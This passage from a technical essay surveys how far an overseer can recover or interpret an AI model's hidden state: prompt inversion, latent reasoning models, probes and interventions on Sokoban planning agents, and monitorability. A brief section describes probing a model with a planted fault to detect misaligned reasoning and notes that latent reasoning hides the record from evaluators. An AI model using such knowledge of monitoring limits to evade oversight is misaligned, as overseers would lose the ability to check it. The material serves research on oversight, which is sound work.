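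A well-chosen user prompt can reveal much more. In another experiment on GPT-2 with 1,000 candidate hidden tokens, Liu and colleagues used gradient descent to find the user prompt that drove the candidates' next-token scores furthest apart. The largest group of indistinguishable candidates fell to about 1 per cent of the total. This prompt beat every handwritten alternative, including a direct request to print the first token. The result illustrates Hermann and Krener's point that some inputs to a nonlinear system distinguish states that other inputs do not.

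The optimised prompt was a continuous vector, however, so a user couldn't type it into an ordinary text box. It also worked on hidden non-verbal prompts without further optimisation, but did poorly on both kinds of memory. It is still unknown whether a better prompt could reduce the group to a single candidate.

Hidden state can also conceal later behaviour, since Liu and colleagues found states that produce the same text at first and different text afterwards.

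### Recovering the input from the activations

A similar-sounding result concerns recovering a network's input from its internal state, rather than its internal state from its output. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that a transformer language model's map from prompts to activations is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts give different activations. The map takes a prompt s to r(s; θ), the final vector at the last token in a network with weights θ.

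To see why it is injective, take two different prompts s and s′ and consider the squared distance between their vectors,

$$d(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

as a function of the weights. The operations in a standard transformer are smooth enough to make d real-analytic, which means that a convergent power series describes it near every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, in the way that a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that separates s from s′, so d isn't zero everywhere. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have probability zero of landing where the two prompts collide. Training could still push the weights onto that set, but the researchers show that a step of gradient descent can't squash a region with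 volume into a set without any. The guarantee therefore survives any finite number of training steps.

They also searched directly for collisions among 100,000 prompts (about 5 billion pairs) and found none in any model they tested. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last, while the threshold for a collision was one millionth.

Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the prompt from the activations at every position in a layer. The activations at position t depend only on the tokens up to t, so the algorithm tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the recorded activations, then does the same for the second, and so on. In a test on GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in about 28 seconds each on average. The theorem implies that the last position alone is enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues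 leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies the same inversion for GPT-2, also treats the existence of a unique answer as settled and the computation needed to find it as the difficulty.

SIPIT recovers the input text from known activations. The overseer in Liu and colleagues' study wants to infer the state from text, so injectivity doesn't help him. The two results are compatible because the activations preserve information that the output text loses. A change in the hidden token changes the activations and would normally change the scores a little, but the selection rule keeps only the top-scoring token. The scores do carry information about the input. Nikolaou and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct the prompt approximately from next-token probabilities.

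Liu and colleagues define the "meaning" of a text as the set of all texts to which the network gives exactly the same scores, and suppose that each set has many members. The theorem undercuts this idea. If different prompts almost never share a final vector, and the scores preserve the difference between vectors, nearly every set contains a single text.

Injectivity that holds in theory can also be fragile in practice, just as two states can pass the rank test and still give nearly identical outputs. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. It reports a modest number with activations rounded to 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, not the activations. The hardest pairs of prompts also moved closer together as the text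 grew longer.

The theorem can't extend to the Dreamer agents' images. It doesn't cover deliberate rounding, and the 2020 agent's $z_t$ has so few possible values that many different images must share a value. If a worker is missing from the image decoded from the robot's state, the worker may therefore be missing from the state too. By contrast, a language model's exact prompt can almost surely be recovered from its activations.

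### Models that reason in continuous vectors

Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps as text. Latent reasoning models keep some or all of those steps as vectors, which saves computation and removes the limit on what a single token can carry. They are a practical example of the continuous feedback that makes Liu and colleagues' first theorem fail.

The two designs that researchers have examined most closely are Coconut and CODI. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, describe both with the same equations. Writing p for the prompt,

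$$h_t = F_\theta(p, e_1, \ldots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

where $F_\theta$ is the transformer, $h_t$ is its final vector at the last position, and $e_{t+1}$ is the vector that goes in as the next input. In Coconut, g leaves the vector unchanged. In CODI, it is a small trained network. After a set number of these latent steps, the model returns to ordinary tokens and writes its answer.

When a model reasons in latent steps instead of written ones, an outside evaluator loses the record of its reasoning, because the answer is the only text he gets. An engineer who has the weights and the full prompt loses much less. The latent steps involve no random draws, so she can run the model again and calculate every vector, but she can't read the vectors as she could read written steps.

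An analyst may be able to translate some of a model's latent vectors into words and numbers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B with six latent steps. They compared each latent vector with the model's vocabulary and listed the ten closest tokens. In one problem, a woman solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The subtotals, 30 and 40, and the total, 70, appeared in the right order among the closest tokens. They found a complete correct chain of steps in 65 to 93 per cent of the arithmetic problems that the models got right, depending on the model.

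Those searches used a known solution as a guide. The researchers also devised a method that doesn't need one. It proposes candidate steps and checks whether the decoded tokens change as expected when the prompt changes. It found a verified chain for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones, which limits its use in accident investigation, where something has gone wrong.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the reasoning short on two sets of logic puzzles and found that the models rarely needed any of their latent steps to reach the same answer. Models that reasoned in text needed 47 to 98 per cent of their steps. This makes a parallel search through many paths in the latent steps, which earlier work had proposed, a poor explanation of Coconut's success on these puzzles.

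Aswal and colleagues trained a control model with the same format and training schedule as Coconut but replaced the fed-back vectors with fixed, learned tokens. Intermediate results of the arithmetic appeared in this model more often than in CODI. The apparent search pattern also appeared, even though the model had no continuous feedback. Decoding a plausible step from a latent vector doesn't show that the feedback produced the step or that the answer depends on it.

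Removing the latent steps tests directly how much a model depends on them. On graph puzzles, Coconut's accuracy fell only from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent. On arithmetic, it fell from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent, and CODI's fell from 41.8 to 25.6. But the arithmetic accuracy of a Coconut variant with a disturbed training schedule rose from 30.8 to 39.1. How much the latent steps matter therefore depends on the task and the training.

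*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports a more positive result: in models of up to 8 billion parameters, a simple linear map can reconstruct the written reasoning steps from latent vectors with high fidelity. Given Aswal and colleagues' controls, that finding alone wouldn't establish how the model reasons. The paper also reports that reasoning improved after the latent vectors were changed along directions its probes identified. This evidence is more relevant because it concerns the vectors' effect on reasoning.

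An overseer may not need the whole chain of reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) defines monitorability as whether someone can detect a particular property from a model's outputs, even if the written reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision. This resembles functional observability, except that functional observability requires exact recovery, while detection can be statistical. The paper also describes how Ramjee (2026) trained a probe on the latent vectors of a Coconut-style model with a planted fault. The probe detected misaligned reasoning even when the answer looked fine, but this also required access to the model's internals.

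### Ranking hidden units with Gramians

Some researchers have tried to apply the observability Gramian to neural networks. It applies most naturally to state-space models, a family of language models that includes Mamba and keeps an explicit recurrent state alongside the text. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) defines the Gramian for Mamba's state and interprets its eigenvalues in the usual way. But Mamba stacks many layers, so a state that strongly affects its own layer's output may still have little effect on the final scores.

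Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, applies the method to feedforward networks, which have no memory at all. He treats the activations of all hidden units together as a state h, picks one input, and approximates the network near that input by two linear maps:

$$\delta h \approx B\,\delta v, \qquad \delta y \approx C\,\delta h$$

Here δv is a small change in the input (Moon's x), δh is the resulting change in the hidden units, and δy is the change in the output. There are no time steps, so he sets the matrix A to zero, and only the first term of each Gramian survives:

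$$W_C = BB^{\mathsf T}, \qquad W_O = C^{\mathsf T}C$$

The controllability Gramian $W_C$ measures how strongly the input moves each unit, and the observability Gramian $W_O$ measures how strongly each unit moves the output. Their diagonal entries are squared slopes. Moon computes an importance score for each unit from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the product of the two matrices.

Moon's two examples have four and six hidden units. The smaller one has one input, one output and two hidden layers of two units each. The last column of the table below is calculated from his published weights and slopes.

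| Hidden unit | Controllability | Observability | Importance | Slope of the output with respect to the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, unit 1 | 0.548 | 0 | 0.191 | 0.27 |
| Layer 1, unit 2 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.020 | −0.37 |
| Layer 2, unit 1 | 0.215 | 0.474 | 0.075 | 0.69 |
| Layer 2, unit 2 | 0.005 | 0.192 | 0.002 | −0.44 |

Both first-layer units have an observability score of zero, although changing either one changes the output. The scores are zero because C is defined to include only direct connections to the output, so it omits effects that pass through the second layer.

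The unit with the highest score on Moon's measure of importance is therefore completely unobservable according to his Gramian. With only one input, the leading eigenvector is B rescaled, so the ranking depends entirely on how strongly the input moves each unit. The leading Hankel singular value, which Moon presents as the strength of the main internal pathway, is 0.288, simply the slope of the output with respect to the input.

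A high observability score doesn't mean an overseer can reconstruct the unit's value either. If the hidden units could vary freely, as the parts of a dynamical system's state can, one output couldn't determine four of them. For example, a small rise in the first unit of layer 2 and a rise about 1.6 times as large in the second would cancel out in the output. In the actual network, the input and the weights fix all four values, so an overseer who has both can calculate them without a Gramian.

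The scores also hold only near the chosen input. In the network with six hidden units, Moon moved the input to a region where the units respond weakly. The leading singular value dropped from 0.198 to 0.060, and a different mix of units contributed to it. He describes the method as a starting point from a control engineer, and expects that large language models would need approximations because their full Gramians are too big to compute. A high importance score shows that small changes to one particular input strongly affect a unit, but it doesn't show whether that unit represents a person in the aisle.

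## What does it take to interpret a latent state?

An engineer who has every number in the warehouse robot's latent state still has to find out which of them, if any, represent a person in the aisle. Interpretability researchers usually do this in five steps. They propose a variable that the network might represent, train a probe to read it from the activations, and compare the probe with controls. They then intervene on the activations to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Finally, they trace the circuit, the connections that write and read the variable.

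Two research groups have between them taken one kind of game-playing agent through all five steps, so it makes a good main case.

### A game that rewards planning

The best-known early example used the board game Othello. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained probes that recovered the board position from the activations of a network that had seen only lists of moves, and Nanda and colleagues then showed that linear probes were enough. Both groups looked for the current state of the game, while researchers in the later work on the puzzle game Sokoban looked for what an agent was going to do.

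A Sokoban player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agents in both studies use a design called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each of an agent's three layers keeps a grid laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. A channel is one of those 32 numbers, taken across every square. The layers update three times before each move, and each update is called a tick. On an 8-by-8 board, the three grids hold 3 × 8 × 8 × 32 = 6,144 numbers. Each layer also carries a second grid of the same size, so x has 12,288 numbers.

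Unlike the Dreamer agents, DRC is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of the game to plan with. It still behaves as if it plans. For example, it solves more levels when given extra ticks before its first move. A large collection of learned habits might produce the same behaviour, so researchers examined its internal state.

### Proposing a variable and training a probe

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two variables for each square. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Each variable can be up, down, left, right or never. The values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after an episode had ended.

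The choice of variable limits the rest of the analysis, because a probe can find only what its labels describe. If the agent had planned with some property of the whole board, probes for single squares might have failed, making it look as if the agent had no plan. A failed probe also doesn't show that the information is missing, since the network may store it in a form that this kind of probe can't read.

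The probes were linear. Let g be the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square. For each value k, the probe has a list of 32 weights, $w_k$, and computes the score

$$s_k = w_k^{\mathsf T} g$$

The probe then picks the value with the highest score. With 32 weights for each of five values, it has 160 weights, too few to memorise much of the training data from 3,000 episodes. Simplicity also matters because a powerful probe might compute the plan itself from any board information in the state.

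Most squares have the value "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. For each value, F1 combines the share of the probe's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. The macro score is the unweighted average over the five values, so a probe that always predicts "never" scores at most 0.2.

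### Comparing the probe with controls

To check that the probes weren't computing the plan themselves, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. The probes trained on the agent's state did far better in every layer. Adding the surrounding 3-by-3 patch to the input helped the raw-board probes considerably but barely helped the agent-state probes. The agent therefore seems to store its plan for each square at the matching place in its own grid.

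The agent also had to stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' scores rose over those ticks even though the board hadn't changed, so the improvement must have come from the agent's own processing.

A probe can pass such checks and still track something that only coincides with the intended variable. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe probes that seemed to detect whether a language model took a statement to be true. The probes were more than 80 per cent accurate on common facts, but the statements included no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes were not tracking truth, because when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, roughly chance, even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

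More seriously, a probe can read the right variable from a part of the network that has no effect on behaviour. Suppose the warehouse robot's state contains two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Both are 1 when a person is in the aisle and −1 otherwise. The robot brakes if $h_1$ is positive, and it never uses $h_2$. Three probes, with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), all detect the person perfectly.

The three probes differ only when the engineer uses them to change the state. Starting from (1, 1), she can subtract any multiple of (0, 1) and the robot will still brake. If she subtracts a multiple of (1, 0), the robot stops braking once the multiple exceeds 1. With (½, ½), the multiple has to exceed 2, because half of each change goes into the number that does nothing. Training selects probes for accuracy, on which all three tie, and the usual penalty on large weights favours (½, ½). She could not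 find out which probe points at the number that controls the brakes by testing accuracy on more data of the same kind.

### Intervening on the plan

The test of use is to change the state and watch what the agent does. Bush and colleagues added a probe's own weights to the state at a chosen square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

This raises the score for value k, so if the agent uses the variable, it should act as if k were its plan for that square.

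They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. In one set, the routes were for the agent itself, and in the other they were for a box. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. A trial counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. For comparison, they repeated the trials with random weights of similar size.

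| Layer | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random weights | Box's path, trained probe | Box's path, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights did surprisingly well, though their success rates varied between draws with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points. Some of them probably disrupted the short route enough that the agent avoided it. Without this control, the 56 per cent success rate for the box's path in layer 1 would look much more impressive than it is. In layer 3, however, random disruption can't explain the results, and the agent evidently does act on the variables.

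Bush and colleagues also tested versions of the agent saved at intervals during training. The better the probes could read the plan from a version, the more that version gained from extra thinking time. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the results of the interventions.

### Tracing the circuit

Interventions show that the agent uses the plan, but not how it makes the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out how another DRC agent, trained on images of 10-by-10 boards, makes its plans in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They inspected all 96 channels (32 in each of three layers) and found that they could interpret many of them without a probe. In a "box-right" channel, for instance, a high number at a square means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

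The researchers call 59 of the 96 channels "path channels". Twenty of these hold the paths of boxes, 10 hold the agent's path, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other channels, 8 hold the agent's next action, and 8 mostly mark targets, with some marking boxes and the agent. The researchers found no pattern in the remaining 21.

Labels made by inspection need testing because people easily see patterns that aren't there. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step, then let the network recompute those channels from the current board. This removes memory but keeps the activations close to those that occurred in training. A cruder deletion might break the network for reasons unrelated to the labels. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels.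 The difference isn't due to group size, because erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share by 41.3 per cent.

Using 10,000 moves, they then tried to change the action the agent was about to take. They also compared their channels with the older kind of probe.

| Where they intervened | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
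| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The near-perfect scores are the least informative because they come from channels just before the output, where changing a channel is almost the same as changing the action directly. The agent-movement channels did worse partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was pushing one.

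Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes found a representation that predicts behaviour without causing it. They explain that the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, like the (½, ½) probe for the robot's brakes. The agent-movement results support their conclusion. For box movement, the gap is under 4 points and each figure has a margin of error of more than 2 points, so it would be fairer to say that the probe is slightly less effective there.

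To see how the agent builds its plan, they examined the network's kernels, small grids of weights that the network applies identically at every square. Suppose a box has to go two squares down and two to the right to reach its target:

1. Kernels that process the image switch on path channels next to the box and next to the target.
2. "Plan extension" kernels lengthen these fragments one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Separate kernels handle turns. They have smaller weights, so the plan turns mainly when it can't continue straight on.
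3. Walls and targets contribute negative numbers, which stop the path from running through them.
4. If a path hits an obstacle, the same extension kernels carry the negative numbers back along it and erase it, leaving room for an alternative.
5. Where two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested the last of these mechanisms in a level with two equally good routes. When they removed the kernels connecting the "box-down" and "box-right" channels, both plans stayed active.

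A circuit is more useful than a list of labels because it supports predictions about situations that nobody has tried. For example, Taufeeque and colleagues got the agent, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, to solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying the extension kernels by 1.4, which stabilised longer paths. They also found that the agent usually chooses the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner. The path channels don't represent length, even though the agent lost 0.1 points for each step it took in training. Knowing this, the researchers could make the agent choose the longer of two routes, a result that would be hard to foresee from its ordinary behaviour.

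A circuit diagram can make a network look neater than it is. The clearest kernels in the study are averages over many kernels, and individual ones are often shifted or include an extra square or two. The detailed analysis also covers only one trained network, although the team found the same main mechanisms in four others.

### Is the plan a belief?

The engineer suspects that the robot had a false belief, and it isn't obvious that a plan in a Sokoban agent is a belief at all. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation in a language model belief-like. Each is a matter of degree:

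- **Accuracy:** what the researcher decodes is mostly true, on subjects where the model ought to know the truth.
- **Coherence:** the decoded beliefs are consistent with one another and don't depend on how a sentence is phrased.
- **Uniformity:** the same decoding method works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

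They argue that accuracy and coherence aren't enough to identify a belief, because a property such as "most Westerners believe this" could satisfy both and still differ from truth. They also report weak evidence against uniformity in language models, from a study in which the direction that encoded truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities.

Their criteria carry over fairly well to game-playing agents, though their paper isn't about them. The Sokoban plan does best on use, given the interventions and the memory-erasing experiment. It is accurate in that it predicts what the agent will do. It is also mostly coherent, since the decoded arrows usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, though Bush and colleagues note that plans often contain flaws such as a missing arrow. Uniformity is easy to achieve here because the network applies the same kernels at every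 square and the agent knows only one game. Still, the probes also showed sensible plans in unfamiliar levels, including some with extra boxes or with walls that appeared or disappeared.

Accuracy means something different for a plan than for a belief about the world, because an agent can make a plan true by acting on it, while a belief is true or false whatever the agent does. When Bush and colleagues wrote "never" along the short route, the agent avoided that route, so "never" turned out to be correct. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* adopts a further condition from Harding (2023), that a representation must be capable of misrepresenting. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this redundant for beliefs, because a model that represents truth can always assign the wrong truth value. The condition isn't redundant for the Sokoban plan, which meets it only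 awkwardly, so "intention" would be a better word for the plan than "belief".

The robot's "the aisle is clear" is a different sort of representation. If the engineer writes it into the state while a worker is standing in the aisle, the robot is wrong. We learn little about representations like this from the Sokoban agents, because they see the whole board at every step and don't need to remember where anything is. The robot's recurrent state-space model has to remember the worker after he steps behind a rack. The five steps should work on that model too, but the Sokoban results don't show how well.

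### What a language model can put into words

In the Sokoban studies, the researchers had to guess the variables or recognise them by eye. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's July 2026 paper on its own Claude models, instead takes the candidate variables from the model's vocabulary. For each token, the method finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to output that token, immediately or later.

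Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activations at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and let $h_{\text{final},t'}$ be those at the last layer at the same or a later position t′. The method averages the effect of small changes in one on the other:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The researchers average the derivative over positions and 1,000 varied prompts, because on a single prompt it would mix the model's general tendency to output a word with how that text uses the concept. To read an activation, they multiply it by this average, $J_\ell$, and then score the tokens in the model's usual way. This method, which they call the Jacobian lens, produces a ranked list of words.

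Only about 25 of these word directions are meaningfully active at a time. The part of an activation that such a small set can reproduce, which the researchers call its J-space component, accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the Anthropic researchers swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the predicted answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

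They then tested whether these directions have a special role or whether any representation of the concept would have the same effect. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split the model's representation of each item into its J-space component, which held a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space component for another item's put that item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder, with a change of the same size, did so in 5 per cent. How much variation a component accounts for is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects behaviour.

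Another experiment shows that a model can use a representation in one task but not in another. The researchers gave the model passages in a language that the text never named. With a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task. After the researchers swapped the "Spanish" representation for "French", the model said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when the task was to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. Evidence that a robot uses its "person" direction to plan a route therefore doesn't show that it uses the same direction when it brakes.

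The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length. But no number appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions that represent numbers did not affect the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length, numbers appeared in the lens and the swaps changed the answer.

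The link between the lens and speech is partly built into the method, which selects directions for their effect on the model's words. The results on multi-step reasoning are stronger evidence. The lens covers only concepts that match a single token, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and swaps of number words often failed. Anthropic ran the main experiments on models whose weights outsiders can't inspect, although readings for open models are available online.

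### Do networks compute in ways that people can follow?

All of this work assumes that a network's computation has a structure people can understand. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, given enough time and good tools. In its weak form, this holds only for most of the important behaviour. Networks might instead depend on "alien concepts", which affect their behaviour but which no explanation could make comprehensible to us. If such concepts are common and important, interpretability may be unable to reach its goal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle without supporting arguments, as a conjecture for others to make precise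 and then prove or refute.

The best reply so far is that researchers keep finding structure they can follow. Nobody taught the Sokoban agents to search, but they learned something that resembles bidirectional search, a textbook method, and the researchers could label 75 of the 96 channels. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list in that order across successive layers.

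These successes come from favourable cases, though. A DRC agent's memory has the same layout as the board, so the researchers knew where to look, and they already knew what a Sokoban plan looks like. The warehouse robot's latent state has no such layout. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that explanations of large language models mostly describe simpler algorithms, and that some of the most extensive hold only for the prompt studied. There is also a selection effect, because researchers recognise a concept when they can name it. A record of named concepts therefore can't show that alien ones are rare. On this evidence, the weak principle looks plausible for small agents in orderly games and is undecided for large models.

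### Knowing that nothing was missed

The 21 unlabelled Sokoban channels might hold concepts unfamiliar to humans, routine bookkeeping or nothing of interest. They belong to a group of 37 channels, and erasing the memory of that group cut the solve rate by 10.5 per cent, which limits how much the unlabelled channels can matter on average. The other 16 are labelled, so the share of the drop due to the unlabelled ones is unknown. The network also recomputed all 37 from the current board, so the experiment doesn't measure what they contribute within a single step.

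No general method exists for showing that an explanation of a network is complete. Reading out every concept a tool can find isn't enough. In the line-length experiment, the model used a quantity that the lens missed, and the researchers knew to look for it only because the behaviour was impossible without it. They would have no such clue to an unknown quantity that affects behaviour once in a million steps.

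Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that an explanation is always relative to a chosen level of precision. A rough explanation can be enough to steer a model, but guaranteeing its behaviour takes a much finer one. By that standard, the Sokoban circuit is good enough for steering.

An engineer could try to set a statistical limit on how much she has missed. Suppose she disables every component of the robot's network that she can't explain, and its action stays the same in each of 10,000 randomly chosen situations. By a standard rule of thumb, she can be 95 per cent confident that those components change fewer than 3 in 10,000 actions. If the robot chooses ten actions a second, or 36,000 an hour, they could still change about 11 actions an hour. The limit also holds only for situations like those she sampled, which may not have included a worker stepping out from behind a rack.

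## Can a state be reconstructed without being understood, or understood without being reconstructed?

An evaluator can know exactly what a quantity means and still have no way to find its value. A state can also be reconstructed without being understood. The short proof of this relies on the fact that an engineer can build two controllers that behave identically from the outside but use different internal numbers.

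### The same controller in other coordinates

The landing controller carries an altitude belief $x_1$ and a contact belief $x_2$, which fade at rates of 0.9 and 0.5, and it outputs their sum. Suppose another engineer builds it to store these two numbers instead:

$$w_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad w_2 = x_1 - x_2$$

In matrix form, w = Tx. No information is lost, since $x_1 = (w_1 + w_2)/2$ and $x_2 = (w_1 - w_2)/2$. Substituting these into the original equations gives

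$$w(t+1) = TAT^{-1}w(t) = \begin{bmatrix} 0.7 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{bmatrix} w(t), \qquad y(t) = CT^{-1}w(t) = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix} w(t)$$

The starting state (2, 1) becomes (3, 1), so the first output is 3. One step later the state is (2.3, 1.3) and the output is 2.3. Both outputs are the same as before, and so are all later ones.

The new observability matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.2), so its rank is still 2. This holds for any invertible T. Each row $CA^k$ becomes

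$$CT^{-1}(TAT^{-1})^k = CA^kT^{-1}$$

so the whole observability matrix changes from $\mathcal{O}$ to $\mathcal{O}T^{-1}$, and multiplying by an invertible matrix never changes a rank. Kalman built this into his 1963 definition. A system is completely observable if no choice of coordinates separates out a group of variables that affects neither the outputs nor the other variables.

The individual numbers lose their original meanings in the change. $w_2$ is 1 when the beliefs are (2, 1), (51, 50), or (1, 0), where the controller has no contact belief. The contact belief is still in the state, as half the difference between the two stored numbers, but someone who receives the second controller without labels has no reason to calculate that rather than some other combination.

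He might look for combinations that behave simply. This works quite well in the example, where $w_1 + w_2$ shrinks by a steady factor of 0.9 and $w_1 - w_2$ by 0.5, which gives him both beliefs up to a scale factor. But it works only because each belief in the example fades at its own rate. In the version where the contact belief feeds into the altitude belief, one of the two cleanly fading quantities is the altitude belief plus half the contact belief. Even when the method works, he still doesn't know what the slow and fast quantities represent.

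Changing coordinates doesn't affect whether a state is observable, but it can change how strongly observable the state is. For two outputs, changing from x to w lowers the smallest eigenvalue of the observability Gramian from 0.053 to 0.027, because states one unit apart in w are only about 0.7 units apart in x. A claim that a state is "strongly observable" therefore means little unless someone has justified the units.

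### What behaviour leaves open

A linear model is minimal if no model with fewer state variables has the same input-output behaviour. Frazzoli (2011), in *Minimal Realizations*, proves that this is the case exactly when the model is both observable and controllable. Kalman's theorem is that any two minimal models with the same behaviour, (A, B, C) and (A′, B′, C′), differ only by a change of coordinates:

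$$A' = TAT^{-1}, \qquad B' = TB, \qquad C' = CT^{-1}$$

The proof is short for a system with one input and one output. If the system starts from zero and receives a single pulse of input, the outputs that follow are CB, CAB, CA²B and so on, and these determine its response to every other input. The grid with $CA^{i+j}B$ in row i and column j, counting from zero, equals $\mathcal{O}R$, where $R = [B \;\; AB \;\; \cdots \;\; A^{n-1}B]$. Two models with the same behaviour have the same grid, so $\mathcal{O}R = \mathcal{O}'R'$. All four matrices are invertible because both models are observable and controllable. Let $T = \mathcal{O}'^{-1}\mathcal{O}$. Then $R' = TR$, whose first column gives B′ = TB, and $\mathcal{O} = \mathcal{O}'T$, whose first row gives C = C′T. Shifting the grid by one step gives $\mathcal{O}AR = \mathcal{O}'A'R'$, which reduces to TA = A′T.

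The landing controller has no input, but the theorem still applies if we treat its starting state as the effect of one input pulse. *Computer Controlled Systems* (Szederkényi, 2018) gives the same formula for translating between two models. For the two controllers, $\mathcal{O}^{-1}\mathcal{O}'$ turns (3, 1) back into (2, 1). The translation helps only someone who already has a labelled model to translate into.

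Anyone who infers a linear model from behaviour alone therefore ends up with one member of an infinite family. Bryutkin, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Canonical Bayesian Linear System Identification*, describe the choice of internal coordinates as arbitrary and show that it makes statistical estimates of A, B and C badly behaved. They solve the statistical problem with canonical forms, which are rules that pick a single representative for each behaviour. One such form for the landing controller stores its current output and its next output:

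$$v(t+1) = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -0.45 & 1.4 \end{bmatrix} v(t), \qquad v(0) = \begin{bmatrix} 3 \\ 2.3 \end{bmatrix}$$

This model also produces 3, 2.3, 1.87 and so on. Its state is a pair of forecasts, and neither number represents altitude or contact.

Some properties are the same in every member of the family, including the eigenvalues of A and all predictions of future outputs. But Kalman notes that when a linear system's equations change over time, two models of it can agree on every output even though one is stable and the other isn't.

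### How much freedom a trained network has

Kalman wrote in 1963 that nothing was known about the nonlinear case. For neural networks, the answer turns out to depend on the architecture.

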